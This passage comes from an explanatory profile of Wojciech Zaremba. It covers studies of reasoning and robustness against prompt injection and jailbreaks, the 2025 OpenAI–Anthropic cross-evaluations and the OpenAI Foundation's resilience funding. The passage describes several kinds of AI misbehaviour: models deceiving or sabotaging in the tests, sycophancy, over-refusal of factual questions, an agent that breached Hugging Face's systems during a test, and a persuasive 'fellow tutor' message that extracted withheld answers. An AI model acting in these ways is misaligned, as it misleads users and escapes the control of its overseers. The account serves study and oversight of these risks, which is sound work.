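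Most of the tasks were deliberately clear-cut, so that anyone could check whether an attack had succeeded. In one, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked section of the input that was written to make it answer 42. For any given amount of attacker effort, the attack's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. In a few cases the rate rose first, apparently because a model that hardly reasoned couldn't carry out the attacker's instructions. When the model used a web page containing planted instructions to answer questions, longer reasoning reduced the success rate to zero in most settings.

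The team also had 40 people try to make o1-preview break OpenAI's content rules at five levels of reasoning. The testers, who didn't know which level they faced, continued until they had 20 successful prompts for each. The team then tried each level's prompts on the other four levels.

| Reasoning level | Prompts from other levels that worked | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 36% | 11.0 |
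| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (highest) | 19% | 22.6 |

The lowest reasoning level is clearly the weakest. The differences in the number of attempts between levels 2, 3 and 4 are too small to mean much with 20 successes each. Even at the highest level, a persistent person got through after about 23 attempts, so extra reasoning makes an attack take more work but does not prevent it.

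More reasoning did not help when the rules were vague. Attackers could remove the harmful intent from a request until a reasonable model would answer it, and the automatic grader might still count the answer as a failure. In one case a model described in general terms how people had plagiarised academic work. The grader marked this as help with wrongdoing, but the team saw nothing illegal in it. Zaremba and colleagues compare the rules to the law and the model to a judge, and say their study tests the judge in cases where the law is clear. That is a sensible way to isolate the question, but most real safety rules are vaguer.

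Two other exceptions involve the length of the reasoning. Attackers could sometimes get a model, especially o1-mini, to cut its reasoning short, which removed the protection, though developers can watch for unusually short reasoning. At all but the lowest setting, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5 per cent of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical ones, perhaps because the model got stuck in an unproductive loop.

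Later work supports the main result with conditions. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025), Wu, Xiang and colleagues found that more inference-time compute made smaller open models more robust, but reduced robustness when others could access the intermediate steps. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports the largest gains in models that are already fairly robust.

The study is also the best evidence for Zaremba's 2021 suggestion that safety and capabilities "may be the same thing". He meant that a model which behaves predictably is both safer and more useful, and he pointed out that OpenAI's work on human feedback had begun as safety research and ended up improving its products. Longer reasoning makes o1 both better at mathematics and harder to mislead. Zaremba and his colleagues address the concern that this is "safetywashing", or presenting an improvement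 in capability as progress on safety. They answer that models had become less robust on similar tests as pre-training grew, so a more capable model isn't automatically more robust. This is a fair answer for robustness, but it doesn't cover everything Zaremba meant by safety, because a model can reliably follow rules that are themselves unsafe.

### Deciding what the rules should be

Zaremba took up that subject in a Wisdom 2.0 talk posted in March 2025, a few weeks after the robustness study. He said that part of building a model is deciding what personality it should have. Sutskever had argued for "humanity-loving" AI, which Zaremba found compelling but thought was hard to apply to ordinary requests. He asked whether a model should refuse to help a cigarette company revise its emails on the grounds that smoking is bad for people. He also asked who should judge what is good for others, and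 mentioned Prohibition as an attempt that failed.

Zaremba said the closest he had to an answer was that AI should empower its users within limits that include the law, and should not empower someone who wants to start a pandemic. In subjects such as biology, he said, OpenAI needed a detailed list of what was acceptable, so that a model could answer many questions but would not advise someone who sent it photographs of viruses in petri dishes. He also referred to the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave.

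This position is modest and easier to apply than love of humanity. But it leaves a lot to the law, which varies between countries and allows many harmful things, such as cigarettes.

Zaremba was less definite about honesty. He wanted models to admit their mistakes but doubted that they should aim for total honesty, since diners who didn't like a meal often tell the waiter it was fine. He thought this might be acceptable and that helpfulness might be a better standard. But a model that learns to be tactful may also learn to flatter, which researchers call sycophancy. Within months, Anthropic had tested OpenAI's models for it.

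### Testing a rival's models

Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, is one of OpenAI's main competitors. In the summer of 2025, each company ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, and they published the results on August 27. This was a company project, not Zaremba's own research, but some of the results are directly relevant to his ideas.

OpenAI (2025) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with four of its own models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models so that the tests would show how the models themselves behaved. The two Claude models and o3 got perfect scores on a test of keeping a password secret.

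The Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of factual questions when they had no web access. In a test about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers, but it also made up more false ones. Neither behaviour is clearly safer. A refusal misleads nobody, but a model that refuses most questions isn't very useful.

The tests gave mixed support to the idea that reasoning makes models safer. OpenAI asked the models 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 variations, and the reasoning models resisted answering much better than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. In another test, the model had to act as a mathematics tutor without giving away the answers, while users tried to persuade it to reveal them. Sonnet 4 without reasoning did far better on this test than Opus 4 with reasoning.

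OpenAI also ran 100 trials of each of 13 tasks that tempted a model to break a promise, sabotage its work or lie about what it had done. o3 and Sonnet 4 did best, o4-mini did poorly, and Opus 4 did worse with reasoning than without. OpenAI read a model's written reasoning to see why it had deceived someone. Zaremba has also co-authored research on this method, which researchers consider useful but fragile.

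In the tutor test, the most effective message was a calm one from someone who claimed to be a fellow tutor evaluating the lesson. It got the answer out of six of the seven model versions tested, so a company that used one of them to check another would have gained very little protection against that message.

Anthropic's half of the joint tests was less favorable to OpenAI. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that none of the models seemed seriously misaligned and that o3 was the most robust, but that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more likely to help with misuse, including requests about making drugs. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that every OpenAI model except o3 showed some sycophancy.

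These results are a poor basis for ranking the companies. OpenAI had developed many of its tests against its own models, and it found that its automatic grader often marked Claude's more nuanced refusals as failures. The exercise also covered only models that were already public, as Lawfare points out, so it could not catch problems before they reached users.

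## The AI resilience programme at the OpenAI Foundation

In March 2026 Zaremba gave up model research for a job funding work outside OpenAI. Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation and the company, announced in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that Zaremba would be Head of AI Resilience, dealing with the challenges that "inevitably arise from more capable AI". Taylor described Zaremba only as a cofounder of OpenAI and did not say why he was chosen.

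### The Foundation and the company

OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) announced a reorganisation in October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the subsidiary became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated mission as well as serve its shareholders. Both have the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

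This left the Foundation with 26 per cent of the company, then worth about $130 billion. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, Microsoft had roughly 27 per cent, and employees and other investors had the rest. The Foundation will get more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. ProPublica's *Openai Inc* lists total assets of $14.7 million for 2024, although the nonprofit already controlled the business then.

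The Foundation's power over the company comes from special voting rights that let it appoint and replace the company's directors. It also has a Safety and Security Committee that can require safety measures and halt a model's release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a review by lawyers and campaigners who opposed the reorganisation, notes that the committee has used this power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had formally asked for two delays.

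Zaremba works on the other half of the Foundation's job, giving money away. Taylor testified in the same trial that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Taylor's announcement does not give Zaremba a say over which models OpenAI releases.

### The argument of the essay

In June 2026, Zaremba set out his reasons in *Resilience in the age of AI*. He starts with what economists call general purpose technologies, which change a whole society and not just one industry. His examples are fire, the printing press, electricity and the internet. Each developed quickly and brought dangers, and institutions had to catch up.

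People used fire to keep warm and cook, but it also burned down their cities. Societies gradually responded with fire-resistant materials, hydrants, professional fire departments and building codes. They adapted to electricity faster. Thomas Edison's Pearl Street power station lit Manhattan in 1882, and electrocutions and fires followed. Some cities debated whether to abandon electricity. Insulated wires, circuit breakers, independent testing and a national electrical code eventually made electricity safe enough for a child to switch on a light.

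Zaremba thinks AI is on the same course, with risks that mirror its benefits. A model that speeds up biological research could also help someone make a pathogen, and one that writes code could help someone attack critical infrastructure.

Zaremba says OpenAI's early team believed that a good outcome depended mainly on solving technical alignment. He still calls alignment critical, but now considers it "only one part of the puzzle". In his view, society also needs independent research, public infrastructure, coordination across industry and new fields of expertise.

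He has a point. If a company replaces its staff with an AI that does exactly what the company wants, the staff are out of work even though alignment has succeeded. Zaremba similarly told Heath that even OpenAI's safest models wouldn't solve the problem of jobs. Those models also wouldn't make anyone else's models safe.

Finally, Zaremba argues that society has to build its defences while AI is still changing. Resilience to fire took millennia and resilience to electricity took decades, but he expects society to have only years to develop resilience to AI.

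### Where the comparison breaks down

Zaremba was blunter in the interview. "There is no way to align fire," he told Heath, and he said the same of electricity. But he had not given up on alignment in favour of resilience, since the essay makes the safety of models one of the programme's four areas and proposes to fund alignment research.

The history of electricity also supports the case for alignment more than his remark suggests. Hydrants and fire departments respond to fires, but engineers made electricity safer largely by building protections such as insulation and circuit breakers into the electrical system itself. That is closer to making a model safe than to living with an unsafe one.

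A more serious problem with the comparison is that fire has no goals. Zaremba himself warns that models could "break out", deceive people or pursue goals beyond their design. Such a model might behave well only while being tested, whereas a wire that passes inspection behaves the same way afterwards. During a test the month after the essay came out, one of OpenAI's own AI agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). The comparison works much better for lost jobs or careless use than for models that act against their makers.

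Fire safety also improved through disasters. Cities burned, people rebuilt them with better materials, and the next fire did less damage. But an engineered pandemic could do so much harm the first time that the lessons would come too late. If Zaremba is right about speed, there would also be less time to learn from smaller accidents.

Heath objects to the word "resilience" on different grounds. He thinks it shows that Zaremba and OpenAI are comfortable presenting AI's advance as inevitable, something for people to withstand. The essay partly supports his reading, since it treats speed as a property of AI, like the heat of a fire, and does not mention slowing down as a possible defence. But companies choose how fast to develop AI, and OpenAI paused some work on Astra two months later. The Foundation's safety committee can also delay OpenAI's models.

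In Zaremba's defence, one company's pause doesn't stop the others, and people can prepare for harm while trying to prevent it, without thinking it inevitable. Zaremba also says that a good outcome "isn't guaranteed". The objection is a fair criticism of what he left out, but it isn't a reason to oppose the defences he wants to fund.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, who have no stake in OpenAI's view of the future, also support resilience. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on human and organisational change than on the models' abilities. Zaremba is more worried about speed but also supports resilience, so the case for it doesn't depend on settling that disagreement.

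### Biology and cybersecurity

In March, Taylor listed three areas for the programme: biosecurity, model safety and the effects of AI on children. By June, Zaremba had added cybersecurity.

In biology, Zaremba wants defences that work against any pathogen, because nobody can know which one an attacker would make. Indoor air cleaning and protective equipment can work against new viruses, whereas a vaccine has to match a particular one. The programme would also make it harder to get the materials and expertise for a biological weapon, and help people detect outbreaks sooner. Much of this would be useful in a natural pandemic, so the money would not be wasted if the AI threat turned out to be smaller than Zaremba fears.

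Heath found him using *House on Fire*, the epidemiologist William Foege's memoir of the campaign against smallpox, as a guidebook. Foege's method was to find outbreaks quickly and vaccinate the people around each case instead of vaccinating everyone. The model is encouraging because the campaign eradicated smallpox, but nobody was redesigning the virus during that campaign.

Zaremba expects large companies to pay for their own cybersecurity. The programme would focus on important organisations that have less money and would be slow to adopt AI defences. It would also prepare for new security problems that AGI might bring.

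The OpenAI Foundation's job notice for a *Program Director, Formal Methods* gives a better idea of the technical plan. Programmers usually make software safer by finding flaws and repairing them one at a time. Formal methods are ways of proving mathematically that a program cannot have certain flaws. For example, a proof could show that an attacker cannot overwrite other parts of a computer's memory by sending a program a very long message over the internet.

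1. An engineer writes a precise rule, for example that the program must never write outside the space reserved for the message.
2. An AI writes the program, together with a proof that it obeys the rule for every possible message.
3. A separate, much simpler program checks each step of the proof.

If the proof passes, no message of any length can cause that flaw, and nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the program. The Foundation hopes this will let defenders eliminate whole classes of flaws. It wants to make formal methods a central part of its cybersecurity work, fund them through grants, contracts and short technical projects, and have significant work under way within months.

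The approach is well suited to a world in which AI makes both attacks and proofs easier to produce. But a proof covers only the rule somebody wrote down. It won't stop an employee from giving away a password, and most organisations run a lot of old software that nobody has proved anything about. The notice partly acknowledges this by asking for someone who understands the gap between a successful proof and a usable system.

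### Model safety and young people

Model safety is the area closest to Zaremba's own research. AI companies already spend heavily on it, so he proposes to fund what they are badly placed to provide: independent institutions that test models, public infrastructure for checking that companies use them safely, and alignment research that helps the whole field. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but an independent institution would not compete with the company it was testing.

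OpenAI Foundation's *Program Officer, AI Model Safety* advertises for a "founding grantmaker" who would find and investigate promising projects and recommend grants to the board. The person would also find people to start organisations that ought to exist but don't. For now, they would report to Lennart Heim, who is known for his research on the governance of computing power and runs a different team. This suggests that model safety had no head of its own yet when the Foundation posted the notice.

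The OpenAI Foundation's *Program Officer, AI Resources* says Heim's team will give grantees access to AI models and computing power, on the theory that increasingly capable AI can help solve the problems it creates. A small biosecurity group might get far more done with a large allowance of model time than with another employee. One of the team's research questions is whether such help is worth more than cash.

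One of Heim's officers would manage the relationship with OpenAI's business and obtain models and computing power from it. The officer would also negotiate with other suppliers. Without them, a group that tests OpenAI's models could depend on OpenAI for its tools as well as its funding.

The plans for young people are the least developed. Zaremba wants to begin with independent research on how AI affects learning, development and human relationships. The results should inform safety standards for products and help schools and families decide how to use them. Starting with research is sensible when so little is known, though children are already using the products. The research will also be a good test of the Foundation's independence, because work it pays for could help the case of those suing OpenAI. Not For Private Gain notes that Florida's attorney general and others have sued the company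 over its protections for minors.

### How much money there is

The Foundation's $25 billion commitment covers both AI resilience and life sciences, although Heath calls the programme a $25 billion bet on AI resilience. Neither Taylor nor Zaremba has said how much of the money is for resilience. Euronews (2025) reported that the Foundation had also not said how quickly it would spend the money.

Some funding that sounds related to the programme comes from the company. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes grants the company gave in August 2026 to 14 projects on economic opportunity and "societal resilience". The $1 billion for cyberdefence that The Straits Times reported in September is also a commitment by OpenAI, not part of Zaremba's programme.

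| Announced | Amount | Purpose | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $25 billion, no timetable | Life sciences and AI resilience | Foundation |
| March 2026 | At least $1 billion over a year | All the Foundation's programmes | Foundation |
| April 2026 | $100 million | Alzheimer's disease | Foundation |
| May 2026 | $250 million | Jobs and the economy | Foundation |
| June 2026 | Over $130 million, not yet final | AI resilience | Foundation |
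| September 2026 | Over $125 million | Public data for health research | Foundation |
| September 2026 | $1 billion | Cyberdefence, starting with essential US services | Company |
| October 2026 | $50 million | Community nonprofits | Foundation |

The Foundation's five specific sums from April to October total about $655 million, so the target of $1 billion by March 2027 looks reachable. Resilience accounts for a fifth of that total, or closer to three-fifths if the work on jobs is included. Zaremba considers that work part of the wider resilience agenda, though the Foundation set it up as a separate programme.

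Zaremba promised in June that the Foundation would soon make the resilience grants public. The Foundation has been quicker to give names for its other programmes. In *Public Data for Health*, Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) describe individual projects, such as open datasets for predicting how the body absorbs a drug, and the Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announces 163 recipients. At the start of October, the Foundation's home page still listed Zaremba's June essay as the latest news from AI Resilience. A Foundation recruitment post from August mentions support for detecting new biological threats but does not name the recipients.

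At the end of 2025, before Zaremba arrived, the Foundation held $140.2 billion in OpenAI shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares, according to figures published in December 2026 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). It gave away about $41 million in 2025, nearly all of it in a single round of grants to community nonprofits, so the figures don't show how much it spends on resilience.

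### Objections to the funder

By September 2026 the Foundation's holdings were worth close to $200 billion. Not For Private Gain points out that $1 billion a year is less than 1 per cent of that, whereas American law requires private foundations to pay out about 5 per cent, which would be $10 billion here. The rule doesn't apply to the Foundation because it legally counts as a public charity, as Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*

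The Foundation's slow first year is understandable. Its wealth is in shares, not cash, it made its first full-time hires only in March, and in August it was still a small team trying to fill more than 20 jobs. But the pace of spending is hard to reconcile with Zaremba's view that society has only a few years to prepare. At $1 billion a year, the $25 billion would last 25 years even if none of it went to other programmes.

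The other objection is that the Foundation's wealth depends on the company whose risks it is supposed to help manage. If a group funded by Zaremba's programme found a flaw that delayed a model and reduced OpenAI's value by 1 per cent, the Foundation's shares would lose about $1.4 billion, based on the end-of-2025 figures. That is more than ten times the value of the resilience grants Zaremba described in June.

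Zaremba's own example of electricity shows a better arrangement. Underwriters Laboratories, which he praises as an independent tester, began with the backing of fire insurers, who had a financial interest in finding faulty wiring because they lost money when it burned down a building. The Foundation, by contrast, becomes richer when investors are confident in OpenAI.

The people who approve the grants also have divided loyalties, since nearly all the Foundation's directors sit on the company's board. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026), Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation said the two organisations were tied together "not just at the hips but at the ankles". Catherine Bracy, head of the nonprofit TechEquity, called the Foundation "a glorified corporate social responsibility program".

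Taylor says the connection is an advantage because the more OpenAI succeeds, the more the Foundation has to give away. That is true, but it doesn't address the worry about grants that might hurt the company. Supporters of the structure can also point to Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls a drug company and funds research with the proceeds. Critics reply that the Danish foundation's board is fully independent.

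There is some evidence that the Foundation will fund its critics. PICO California, a community organising network, belongs to a coalition that campaigns for more independence from OpenAI. PICO received $450,000 with no special limits on its advocacy, and said it would keep campaigning. But OpenAI has subpoenaed members of the same coalition in its legal fight with Musk. Not For Private Gain, which criticises almost everything else about the Foundation, counts Zaremba's appointment as a sign of progress.

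Diversifying the Foundation's investments, as the coalition wants, would weaken the objection, and so would a more independent board. The Foundation could sell some shares without losing control, because its power to appoint directors comes from special voting rights. OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that by late October 2026 a second director, besides Kolter, would serve on the Foundation's board but not the company's. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, joined the Foundation's board in September and would meet that condition if he stayed off the company's board.
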